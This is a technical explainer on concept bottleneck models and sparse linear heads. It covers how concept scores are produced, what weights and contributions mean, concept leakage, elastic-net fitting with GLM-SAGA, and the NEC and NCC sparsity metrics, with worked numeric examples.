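# Sparse linear classifiers over concept scores, and how far their weights can be read

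## Concept scores, linear heads and what a weight can mean

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that predicts the class of an input only from scores for named concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, it first produces a number for "red head", a number for "rosy breast" and so on through a fixed list. A second, much simpler stage then turns those numbers into a species. An ordinary image classifier also computes a layer of numbers just before its answer, but those numbers have no names, and a person learns very little from looking at them. The idea of predicting concepts first is older, but the current name comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which writes the model as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to concept scores and f maps those scores to a prediction. The paper tested such models on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no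 attributes as concepts and a single linear layer as f. They misclassified between 20% and 24% of test images, depending on how the two stages were trained, while a comparable network without the concepts misclassified 17.5%.

Many later versions have three parts, which Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, lay out in order. A backbone, meaning a network whose parameters usually stay frozen, turns the input into features. A scoring step turns the features into concept scores. A linear head then adds up weighted concept scores to give each class a score of its own:

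$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the score of concept j, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that the head gives concept j for class k, and $b_k$ is a constant for class k. The model predicts the class with the highest $s_k$. To get probabilities, it applies softmax, which exponentiates each class score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

Linear heads are attractive because each class score is exactly a sum of one term per concept. For this reason, *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) offers the weights as a way to explain what information a model uses. But a person can read only a limited number of weights. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the model for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 4,505 concepts and so about 4.5 million weights. A penalty during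 fitting made this head sparse, leaving 34,550 weights nonzero, or roughly 35 per class, whereas a dense head keeps nearly all its weights.

Even a very sparse head explains only the step from concept scores to class. A neural network still computes the scores themselves, such as a photograph's high score on "red head", and Oikarinen and colleagues concede that everything before the concept scores is mostly a black box.

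### Where the scores come from

Concept scores have four common sources.

- Human labels: Koh and colleagues trained a network to reproduce concept labels that people had already attached to the training images.
- Example images: Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 50 pairs of images with and without a concept, fitted a linear boundary between their features, and scored new images by how far their features extend along the direction perpendicular to it.
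- CLIP similarity: CLIP is a vision-language model that maps pictures and phrases into one shared space, and both *Language in a Bottle* (2022) and *CHOQOLATE* (2026) use the inner product of the image's vector and the concept phrase's vector as the score.
- Imitation of CLIP: Oikarinen and colleagues fit a linear projection from the features of any backbone so that its outputs rise and fall with CLIP's similarities across the training images.

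The last two need no human concept labels, hence the name label-free.

Each source can introduce a different kind of error. Example images often come from another collection, and Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that the same concept may look different there, so a direction learned on one collection fits the other poorly. Labels from a vision-language model avoid that problem but introduce systematic errors, such as always predicting "sky" and "clouds" together. These don't cancel out over many images, as random errors can.

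### Weight and contribution

The example below shows the arithmetic for a toy head with three concepts and two species. The numbers are invented, and both constants are zero.

| Concept | Score for one photograph | Weight for red-headed woodpecker | Contribution | Weight for rose-breasted grosbeak | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| rosy breast | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.96 |
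| thick beak | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Class score | | | 2.4 | | −0.86 |

The woodpecker wins, with a softmax probability of about 96%.

A concept's contribution is its weight times its score. The linear head uses the same weights for every photograph, but the contributions change with the scores. Suppose that in a second picture a branch hides the bird's head, so that "red head" scores 0.1 and "rosy breast" scores −1.5. The contributions to the woodpecker are now 0.1 and 0.75, so the concept with the smaller weight contributes more. Ranking concepts by weight can therefore give a different order from ranking them by contribution, without either ranking being wrong.

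The choice also affects what counts as sparse. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average number of contributions needed to explain a prediction to a chosen level of coverage. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports both for one ImageNet model, whose head used 2,343 different concepts across its classes at an NEC of 5 and 2,572 at an NCC of 5 with 95% coverage. NCC allows for concepts that matter in a few photographs and contribute little or nothing in the rest.

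A concept with zero weight for a class in the table can still affect that class's probability. "Thick beak" has no weight for the woodpecker, yet a thicker beak makes the woodpecker less probable, because it raises the grosbeak's score and softmax depends only on differences between class scores. Interpreting one class's weights therefore requires looking at the other classes' weights too.

### Standardised scores, and absence as evidence

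Raw CLIP similarities fall in a narrow range that differs between concepts, so weights over them are hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore standardise each concept's scores by subtracting their mean over the training images and dividing by their standard deviation. If "rosy breast" has a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a raw similarity of 0.18 becomes (0.18 − 0.22) / 0.05 = −0.8, the value in the table. The woodpecker's weight for this concept is −0.5, so the lack of a rosy breast adds (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4 to the woodpecker's score.

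Real heads do this as well. In one bird photograph that Oikarinen and colleagues discuss, "a red head" contributed most to the correct answer, red-headed woodpecker, and the absence of "a rosy breast" added to it. Their charts mark such cases with NOT, which can be slightly misleading because the label has two meanings. It marks a negative weight in a chart of a class's weights, but in a chart for a single image it marks a concept whose score is below average, whatever the sign of the weight.

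"In favour" here means in favour compared with an average training image, because the scores are standardised. In raw units the same head has a weight of −0.5 / 0.05 = −10 for "rosy breast", which contributes −10 × 0.18 = −1.8, and the class constant rises by 2.2 to compensate. The total is still 0.4 and every prediction is unchanged, but "rosy breast" now appears as evidence against the woodpecker. *CHOQOLATE* rescales each concept to run from 0 to 1 over the training images, and on that scale a negative weight can only subtract (unless a new image falls below the training range). Standardising is a reasonable convention with some theory behind it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the same quantity, coefficient times distance from the mean, to divide a linear model's output among its inputs.

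A below-average score also doesn't necessarily mean that a concept is absent. If an idealised concept is either present or absent, and is present in a share p of the training images, its absence has a standardised score of −√(p / (1 − p)). That is about −0.1 for a concept in 1% of images and −2 for a concept in 80%. With equal weights, the absence of the common concept therefore counts about twenty times as much. So a long list of NOTs in an explanation tends to reflect how common the missing concepts are, as well as how much the head relies on them.

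### Correlated concepts and leaky scores

Unlike the arithmetic so far, reading a weight as a fact about its concept depends on what the scores measure. This introduces two complications.

Two concepts are correlated when their scores tend to go up and down together across inputs. For standardised scores, the correlation coefficient is the average product of the two scores, and it ranges from −1 to 1. In a well-known set of celebrity photographs, for example, beards and neckties appear together almost exclusively in pictures of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that the concept vectors for "beard" and "necktie" learned from such pictures point in nearly the same direction, and that pushing an image generator towards neckties also produces moustaches.

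Beards and neckties are correlated because of who wears them. Other concepts are correlated because of what the words mean. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of "black", which entails "dark colour". For "sky" and "clouds" above, the scoring step itself can create the correlation. A person would want to treat these three cases quite differently, but the head receives correlated columns of numbers in all of them.

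Leakage is information in a concept score that helps predict the class but is not part of the named concept. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, with tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope) among its concepts. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. Training can then encode information about spread in the grade score, so a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

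A score can leak and still be accurate. As Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, a score that predicts a concept does not necessarily encode only that concept. Leakage can occur even when the scoring step is trained without class labels, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to classify digits as odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both concepts was always no, and a classifier using the true labels could only guess, at 50% accuracy. They trained the scoring step first, without the odd-or-even labels, then fitted a classifier on its scores, which reached 69%. A score for "is a 4" is a matter of degree, so it also records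 how much another digit looks like a 4, which helps identify that digit. The result shows that the scores contained information about whether a digit was odd or even, but 69% is not an estimate of what a linear head would achieve with them, because the classifier was a small neural network. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage can also mislead readers about a concept's importance, since a "tremor" score may predict Parkinson's disease well even where tremor itself is not strongly correlated with the disease in the data.

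Leakage, which is easily confused with correlation, occurs when a concept score contains more information about the class, or about another concept, than the concept's true label does. Perfect yes-or-no labels for "beard" and "necktie" would still be correlated, but they would not leak any information.

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete (a list without "scales" is a poor basis for recognising reptiles), so an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere. On this view, leakage is benign when the part of a representation that stands for the concept stays separate from the rest. This is a fair point about accuracy, but leakage still makes the weights of a plain linear head harder to interpret, because each concept has only one number, and a single weight multiplies both the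 concept and the leaked information in it.

### Three questions to ask of a weight

*Language in a Bottle* describes its weight matrix as "representing the importance of each concept", and most of the literature uses "importance" just as freely. The word covers at least three different questions, which one example can illustrate. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on scenes where photographs of a wine glass often also contain a dining table. Suppose a head for "wine glass" gives the concept "dining table" a weight of 0.4.

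The model question is what the fitted model computes. If the "dining table" score rises by one standard deviation and the other scores stay fixed, the class score rises by exactly 0.4. This holds even if the concepts are correlated and the score leaks, because it describes only the head's arithmetic, not what the score measures or what causes what in the world. Koh and colleagues note that a model could use swelling to predict arthritis, and that correcting its swelling score could improve the prediction, even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

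The data question is which concept predicts the class in the data, given the other concepts. The answer depends on what else is on the list. A score for tables may add nothing if the model also has a very good score for "glass stem", but it may add a lot if the stem score is poor. A weight is at best an estimate of the answer, and when concepts are correlated, heads with quite different weights can predict about equally well.

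Chen and colleagues distinguished attributions that are true to the model from attributions that are true to the data. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). An attribution true to the model gives BMI exactly zero, while one true to the data gives it some credit because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. The second kind averages over different sets of known features, so it is related to the data question but not identical to it. Neither kind is better in general. For rejected loan applicants, changing the features ranked highest by attributions true to the model lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes produced the outcome, attributions true to the data, which share credit among correlated genes, recovered more of the 40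 from a sparse linear model.

The definition question is whether a person would say the concept defines the class. For "dining table" the answer is plainly no, whatever the photographs contain. That answer has to come from a person, a field guide or a medical textbook, not from the head. The evidence that weights make sense is often that they match what a person would say. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their skin-lesion model linked blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks to malignancy, as dermatologists do, and that the class "rose" went with "flower", "thorns" and "red". Oikarinen and colleagues show "citrus fruit" contributing to both "orange" and "lemon". These are displayed examples, and a weight can have a sensible name even when the score behind it is leaky. A "thorns" score that mostly responded to garden backgrounds would look just as good in the chart.

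People also use one model to check another. Espinosa Zarlenga compared a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed extra units, a deliberately leaky design, against a CBM whose head was trained on the true concept labels. For each species, the two heads shared an average of 4.31 of their five highest-weighted concepts, close to the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the label-trained CBM. The overlap fell to 2.01 without a training term that rewards correct predictions when the true concept values replace the model's own. This is decent evidence that leakage need not scramble a head's ranking of concepts. The comparison did not test whether the label-trained head would satisfy an ornithologist, and it bears on the definition question only to the extent that it would.

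## How sparse heads are fitted: L1, elastic net and fixed budgets

Deleting all but the largest weights of a dense head, the simplest way to make it sparse, can ruin the classifier. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tried this on a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The dense head was right for 91.5% of sentences. With only its five highest-weighted features it was right for 53.1%, hardly better than guessing, and with everything except those five it was still right for 91.3%. Its largest weights were therefore a very poor guide to how it worked. A second head, fitted to be sparse from the start, was right for 90.4% of sentences, and did equally well with only its top five features. Both heads used a network's unnamed features rather than concept scores, but many concept bottleneck models have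 since adopted the sparse head's fitting method.

### The elastic-net objective

The method is the elastic net, which minimises prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. It is easiest to follow for a single output and squared error:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(b+\sum_j w_j z_{ij}-y_i\Big)^2+\lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_j|w_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2\Big]$$

Here N is the number of training images, $z_{ij}$ is the standardised score of concept j for image i, and $y_i$ is the value to predict. The constant b is not penalised. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and α divides it between L1, the sum of absolute weights, and L2, the sum of squared weights. Setting α to 1 gives the lasso, and setting it to 0 gives ridge regression. Concept bottleneck models typically use α = 0.99, which is almost pure L1.

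A classifier with many classes uses cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over the images. A single λ sets the penalty on the weights of all the classes, and the objective does not force each class to have the same number of nonzero weights.

### Why L1 gives exact zeros

Suppose that the concept scores are uncorrelated with one another and that the target is standardised too. Let $r_j$ be the correlation between concept j and the target. The squared error then splits into a separate piece for each concept, and the best weight for a concept is the w that minimises

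$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - r w + \lambda\alpha|w| + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\alpha)w^2$$

Take a concept with a positive r, start from w = 0 and increase the weight slightly. Each unit of weight lowers the error by about r and raises the penalty by about λα. If r is smaller than λα, the total gets worse, so the best weight is exactly zero. If r is larger, the best weight is the point where the two effects balance. Setting the derivative to zero gives the soft-threshold formula:

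$$w_j=\frac{S(r_j,\lambda\alpha)}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)},\qquad S(r,t)=\operatorname{sign}(r)\,\max(|r|-t,\,0)$$

An L2 penalty produces no such zeros. The slope of w² is zero at w = 0, so moving a weight slightly away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty. With α = 0 the formula becomes r / (1 + λ), which is zero only if r is zero.

With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, the threshold λα is 0.099 and the divisor is 1.001. Three concepts with correlations of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.08 then get these weights:

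- (0.50 − 0.099) / 1.001 ≈ 0.40
- (0.30 − 0.099) / 1.001 ≈ 0.20
- 0, because 0.08 is below the threshold.

A pure L2 penalty with the same λ would give about 0.45, 0.27 and 0.07, and so keep all three.

The example shows two limits on what a person can read from a sparse head. A zero weight doesn't show that a concept is unrelated to the class, since the third concept has a weight of zero but a small correlation with the target. The sizes of the nonzero weights also depend partly on the penalty. The first correlation is 1.7 times the second, but the first weight is twice the second, because the formula subtracts the same amount from both correlations.

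When concept scores are correlated, the weights can no longer be fitted separately, and each weight depends on which other concepts are in the head. The threshold works the same way, but it applies to what a concept adds to the others.

### The regularisation path

Nobody knows in advance which λ will give a readable head. Solvers therefore fit a whole series, starting with a λ so large that every weight is zero and then lowering it step by step. This series of heads is the regularisation path. For the three concepts above it looks like this:

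| λ | Weight for r = 0.50 | Weight for r = 0.30 | Weight for r = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The largest λ worth trying is the one at which the first concept is about to get a nonzero weight. In the single-output case, it equals the largest absolute correlation divided by α, here 0.50 / 0.99 ≈ 0.505. Wong and colleagues try 100 values, from this one down to a thousandth of it, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each λ is about 7% smaller than the one before. The solver starts each fit from the previous solution, which saves a lot of time because neighbouring heads differ very little.

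Whether a concept appears in the published head therefore depends on the point chosen along the regularization path. On the same data, the third concept is missing at λ = 0.1 and present at λ = 0.05. Wong and colleagues choose the sparsest head whose validation accuracy is within 5% of the best on the path. Other researchers fix the number of nonzero weights instead. Both rules are sensible, but someone who reads "the model doesn't use this concept" should know which rule produced the zero weight.

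Wong and colleagues also suggest ranking features' usefulness by the order in which they enter the path. In the classes they plotted, the early features looked closer to the object than the later ones, but this is an impression from a few examples. The formula also gives some reason for caution. When scores are uncorrelated, features enter in order of their correlation with the label, which matches the ranking by weight at every λ. The two rankings can differ only when scores are correlated, which is also when each is hardest to interpret.

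### GLM-SAGA

The elastic net was well established in statistics before anyone applied it to layers of this size. The standard solver, glmnet, uses coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. This is efficient for small problems but hard to run in parallel on a graphics card (GPU). The optimisers in ordinary deep learning software do run on GPUs, but they work poorly with the L1 penalty because it has a sharp corner at zero. To converge, they have to lower the learning rate gradually, and repeat the process for every λ. Wong and colleagues cite a case in which this took about four hours for a single λ.

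Their own solver, GLM-SAGA, combines the path with SAGA, a method that corrects the noise from estimating a gradient on a small batch of examples. GLM stands for generalised linear model, a family that includes the softmax classifier. One update has five steps.

1. Take a batch of training examples and compute each one's residual, the difference between the prediction and the truth.
2. Multiply each residual by that example's scores to get its gradient, and average over the batch.
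3. Subtract the average gradient that the same examples had when the solver last visited them, and add the average of the stored gradients over the whole training set.
4. Move the weights against this corrected gradient, with a fixed learning rate γ.
5. Apply the soft threshold to every weight, using γλα as the threshold and 1 + γλ(1 − α) as the divisor, and store the new residuals.

The correction in the third step matters because the noise in a plain batch gradient doesn't vanish as the weights approach the solution. At a fixed learning rate, this noise keeps the weights fluctuating and can repeatedly make a weight nonzero when it should be zero. The corrected gradient gets less noisy as the weights approach the solution. The solver stops once the weights barely change between updates. Wong and colleagues find that the number of nonzero weights has usually settled by then.

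The solver only needs to store the residuals, one number per image and class, because the gradient of a linear model is the residual times the scores, which are already stored. ImageNet has over a million images and 1,000 classes, so the residuals come to a little over a billion numbers. Storing a full gradient for every example, with 2,048 features per image, would take more than two trillion numbers, which would normally be impossible. Storing only the residuals forces the L2 part of the penalty into the thresholding step, and the convergence proof for this kind of method then no longer strictly applies. Wong and colleagues report that the solver still converges well in practice.

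Both solvers were timed on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with 2,048 features per picture and 100 values of λ. For 1,000 pictures, glmnet took 2 minutes and GLM-SAGA took 9. For all 50,000, glmnet took almost 13 hours and GLM-SAGA took 33 minutes. Because glmnet ran on a six-core processor and GLM-SAGA on a graphics card, the ratio of their times doesn't measure the algorithms alone. The growth in each solver's time is more informative, since going from 1,000 to 4,000 pictures made glmnet about twenty times slower and GLM-SAGA only about twice as slow. GLM-SAGA took roughly six hours to fit a full path for ImageNet.

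### Label-free CBM, step by step

With a solver of this kind, a concept list can run to thousands of entries. Label-free CBM, the model of Oikarinen and colleagues, uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write the list. It prompts GPT-3 for the features that matter most for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt includes two worked examples and runs twice. Because the prompts cover things seen around an object, the list includes concepts like "dining table" for a wine glass by design, and a nonzero weight for such a concept needn't mean that something went wrong.

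The raw list is long and messy, and five filters shorten it:

- Length: the first filter deletes any concept longer than 30 characters.
- Similarity to a class name: a concept goes if its similarity to any class name is above 0.85. The measure is cosine similarity between text vectors, averaged over CLIP and a sentence-embedding model. Without this filter the head could explain "lemon" by the concept "lemon".
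- Similarity to another concept: the same measure removes near-duplicates, with a cutoff of 0.9.
- Presence in the data: the fourth filter takes the five training images with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept and deletes the concept if their average falls below a cutoff chosen for each dataset.
- Learnability: the last filter runs after the next step and removes concepts that the backbone's features can't reproduce.

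The duplicate filter compares the wording of concepts, not their scores, so a filtered list can still contain many correlated concepts. For example, "sky" and "clouds" can both pass the filter even if their scores rise and fall together across photographs.

Next comes the projection from backbone features to concept scores. For each concept, let q be the list of the projection's outputs over the training images and p the list of CLIP similarities for the same images. Both lists are standardised, and training maximises a measure called cos cubed:

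$$\operatorname{sim}(p,q)=\frac{\bar q^{\,3}\cdot\bar p^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar q^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar p^{\,3}\rVert}$$

The bars stand for standardised lists, and the cube applies to each entry separately. Cubing gives extreme images far more influence. An image that scores 3 on both lists adds 729 to the numerator, instead of the 9 it would add without the cube, while an image that scores 1 on both adds 1 either way. The projection therefore learns mainly from images that CLIP rates as clear cases of the concept, or clearly the opposite, and hardly at all from those near the average.

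The learnability filter then drops every concept whose cos cubed similarity on validation images is below 0.45. Oikarinen and colleagues picked this cutoff by hand as a sign that a score is interpretable. The maximum is 1, so a concept can pass with fairly loose agreement, and that agreement is with CLIP rather than with human judgments of the images.

In the last step, Oikarinen and colleagues froze the backbone and the projection and fitted the head with GLM-SAGA, using α = 0.99. They chose λ so that each model had between 25 and 35 nonzero weights per class, which they judged to be still interpretable without losing much accuracy. This budget is much stricter on ImageNet, where it leaves under 1% of the weights nonzero, than on CIFAR-10, where the model has only 128 concepts and even 25 weights per class is about a fifth of them.

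The whole process takes between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics card. Most of the time goes into running the backbone and CLIP over the training images. Those results can be reused, so learning a new model with another concept list or another λ takes less than four hours.

### The heads of Post-hoc CBM and LaBo

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' Post-hoc CBM also has a sparse final layer, according to Oikarinen and colleagues. One version adds a residual term to recover accuracy, computed from the backbone's features without named concepts. The class score in that version is the sum of the concept contributions and the residual, so the concept weights explain only part of the score, however sparse they are.

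*Language in a Bottle* describes LaBo, a model that selects a smaller list of concepts at an earlier stage. The list is meant to be varied and good at telling classes apart, but LaBo has no setting for the number of nonzero weights. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) shows one of LaBo's explanations for a bird photograph. The five largest contributions are 0.02 each, and all the other concepts together add 41.25, which would take about 2,000 more concepts at 0.02 each. The top five therefore explain almost nothing about the decision. When Srivastava and colleagues fitted a sparse head to LaBo's concept scores, the largest contribution for that bird was 3.98 and the concepts outside the top five contributed nothing.

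### Fixing the number of weights

If one model has 30 weights per class and another has thousands, comparing their accuracy is not very informative. Srivastava and colleagues therefore introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), which for a head with C classes is

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[\,w_{kj}\neq 0\,]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the double sum counts the nonzero weights. Accuracy at an NEC of 5 is called ANEC-5. They chose 5 because a person can easily inspect that many concepts. ANEC-avg is the average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They also recommend a small NEC to limit leakage.

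VLG-CBM learns its concept scores from labels produced by an object detector. A language model first proposes concepts for each class, as in Label-free CBM. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts free text, then searches each training image for the concepts proposed for that image's class, and the method keeps boxes with confidence above 0.15. It drops concepts that never get a box, which removes most of those that can't be seen in a picture, such as "loud music". The remaining boxes become yes-or-no concept labels, and a linear layer on top of the backbone learns to predict them. To add variety, some training images are crops around a single box, labelled with that box's concept alone.

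The detector only looks for concepts that belong to the image's own class, so a concept proposed for one species can be labelled "yes" only on pictures of that species. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* objects that learning such a concept is nearly the same as learning the class. If a concept score is close to a class score, one or two weights per class will be enough to predict the class, and the small number of weights is weak evidence that the named concepts explain the decision well.

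To hit an NEC of exactly 5, Srivastava and colleagues fit a path of 50 heads, with λ running from its maximum down to a five-hundredth of it. They take the head whose NEC is nearest to 5 and set its smallest weights to zero until the count is right. For 200 bird species the target is 1,000 nonzero weights, so if the nearest head has 1,040, they set the 40 smallest to zero. This changes the head much less than cutting down a dense one would, because the elastic net has already zeroed nearly all the weights that need to be removed. The budget is an average over the classes, so most species end up with about five weights, but a few have more.

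The same authors measured how many predictions change when a head is cut to five weights per class without being fitted for that budget. On the bird photographs, the cut changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of those of LM4CV, which has a dense head. It changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's, but that head already had about five weights per class, so the low figure isn't evidence that its concepts are better. The test shows that the "top five concepts" of a less sparse head are often not enough to produce its decisions, as Wong and colleagues had found for sentences.

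LM4CV meets the budget by shortening the concept list. It searches CLIP's shared space for a small set of useful directions and names each one after the nearest concept from a language model. Every class has a weight for every concept, so the NEC is the length of the list. With an NEC of 5, all 200 species share five concepts, whereas a sparse head with the same NEC could use up to 1,000. In Srivastava and colleagues' printed examples, photographs of three different birds all get the same five concepts, including a broad tail "shorter than other pelican species".

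### Sparsemax over generated weights

Du, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, set small weights to zero without an L1 penalty. They wanted a model whose concept list can change after training. An ordinary head has one column of fitted weights per concept, so adding a concept requires fitting new weights. Their model instead generates weights with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes the CLIP vector of a concept's text and returns that concept's weight for every class.

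These weights are all nonzero at first. A function called sparsemax then subtracts a threshold ξ from the weights of a class and replaces anything negative with zero. It chooses ξ so that the remaining weights add up to a number τ, the temperature, which the model learns in training. Suppose that the hypernetwork gives four concepts the values 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3 for one class. With τ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5, and the weights become 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. With τ = 2 the threshold is −0.1, and they become 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A higher temperature keeps more concepts. (The paper's prose has it the other way round, but its algorithm gives the result shown here.)

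Like the soft threshold, sparsemax shrinks all of a class's weights by the same amount and cuts them off at zero. In sparsemax, however, that amount depends on the class's other weights, so adding a concept to the list can change the weights of all the others. Sparsemax also produces no negative weights, so a concept can count against a class only through a negative score or by raising the score of another class.

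The weights depend only on the concept texts, not on the image, although Du and colleagues write of selecting concepts for each prediction. The head is therefore fixed for a given list of concepts, and they compare it with other models at an NEC of about 30. The model can adapt to a new list, but only to a limited extent. With a ResNet-50 backbone, a common image network, the ImageNet model classified 66% of images correctly using the concepts it had trained on, but only 29% using a completely new list from another language model, with no further training. The hypernetwork has clearly learned something general about which words go with which classes, but this is a weak basis for reading the weights of concepts it has never seen.

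### When there are few classes

NEC divides the number of nonzero weights by the number of classes, so the total budget shrinks with fewer classes. At an NEC of 5, a head for 1,000 classes has 5,000 nonzero weights, while a head for two classes has 10. No head can use more concepts than it has nonzero weights. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* criticizes NEC mainly for this limit, because a class can look quite different from one picture to the next. For example, a pineapple may be growing in a field or lying peeled on a plate.

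With two classes, the elastic net halves the number of concepts that fit within a given NEC. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two class scores, so weights of 0.8 and 0 for a concept give the same predictions as 0.4 and −0.4. The L1 penalty is 0.8 either way, but the sum of squares falls from 0.64 to 0.32, so even a tiny amount of L2 favours the even split. Each concept in the fitted head then uses two nonzero weights, and an NEC of 5 allows five concepts instead of ten.

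The number of contributing concepts (NCC) avoids the problem by counting contributions to a decision. Write $u_{kj}^{(i)}=|w_{kj}z_{ij}|$ for the absolute contribution of concept j to class k in image i, and choose a coverage level τ, usually 0.95. (This τ has nothing to do with the temperature above.) Then

$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\min\Big\{\kappa:\ \text{the } \kappa \text{ largest } u_{kj}^{(i)} \text{ add up to at least } \tau\sum_j u_{kj}^{(i)}\Big\}$$

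The table shows an invented head that separates "pineapple" from "not pineapple" with eight concepts. The entries are absolute contributions to "pineapple" in two photographs.

| Concept | Fruit in a field | Peeled fruit on a plate |
|---|---|---|
| spiky leaves | 2.00 | 0.03 |
| rough brown skin | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| rows of plants | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| green stalk | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| yellow flesh | 0.04 | 2.00 |
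| cut rings | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| white plate | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| juice | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Total | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In each photograph, the three largest contributions add up to 3.70, or 92.5% of the total, and the fourth brings this to 97.5%, so four concepts are enough for either picture. With evenly split weights, the contributions to "not pineapple" have the same absolute sizes, so the NCC over these two pictures is 4, while the NEC is 8. A limit of 5 on the NEC would remove three of the eight concepts and probably make the head worse at recognising one of the two kinds of picture, whereas a limit of 5 on the NCC would not change the head.

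Researchers control the NCC as they do the NEC, by fitting heads at different values of λ and picking the one that meets the target. The NCC depends on how the scores are scaled. With standardised scores, two heads with the same number of weights can have different NCCs just because one relies on rarer concepts, whose absence contributes very little. A low NCC also means more weights to go through for a person who wants to check the whole head, since the limit applies only to one decision at a time.

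### Selecting concepts for each image

A small NEC limits the number of concepts per class, but a decision among 1,000 classes involves the weights for all 1,000 classes. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) counted a concept as active for an image if its score was nonzero and at least one class had a nonzero weight for it. On ImageNet, the average number of active concepts per image was 4,238 for Label-free CBM and 3,019 for VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5. The counts are high because nearly every concept score is slightly above or below zero, so nearly every concept with a nonzero weight for any class is counted.

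The count is harsh because it includes tiny contributions to unlikely classes on the same terms as the main reason for the prediction. Someone who wants to know why the model chose one finch over another can ignore most of those thousands. But a model with five concepts per class can still use many more than five in a single decision.

Schrodi and colleagues deal with this by putting a gate between the scores and the head. They get their concepts by factorising the backbone's features into recurring patterns. Each pattern is a direction that has no name until someone gives it one, and an image's score is the cosine similarity between its features and that direction. The gate sets most scores to zero, and an elastic-net head with α = 0.99 uses the rest. They tried three gates, all with a learned offset for each concept.

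- ReLU subtracts the offset from the score and replaces negative results with zero. Scores of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05 with an offset of 0.10 become 0.20, 0.02 and 0.
- JumpReLU sets scores at or below the offset to zero but leaves the others as they were, which gives 0.30, 0.12 and 0.
- TopK subtracts the offset and keeps only the k largest results. With k = 1 the scores become 0.20, 0 and 0.

The ReLU gate is one side of the soft threshold, applied to scores instead of weights. The selection therefore depends on the image, since a zero score removes a concept only for that image, whereas a zero weight removes it from a class for every image. ReLU and JumpReLU need an extra penalty in training to keep the number of nonzero scores low. TopK doesn't, because k sets the number directly, which Schrodi and colleagues count as an advantage. They also had to switch off random concepts during training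 because early versions of the model relied too heavily on a single concept.

With the TopK gate, the ImageNet model used an average of 42 of its 3,000 concepts per image. On the bird photographs, the gate kept about a third of the concepts. An earlier gate, which makes a yes-or-no choice for each concept, left about two thirds of the concepts active on ImageNet and all of them active on the bird photographs.

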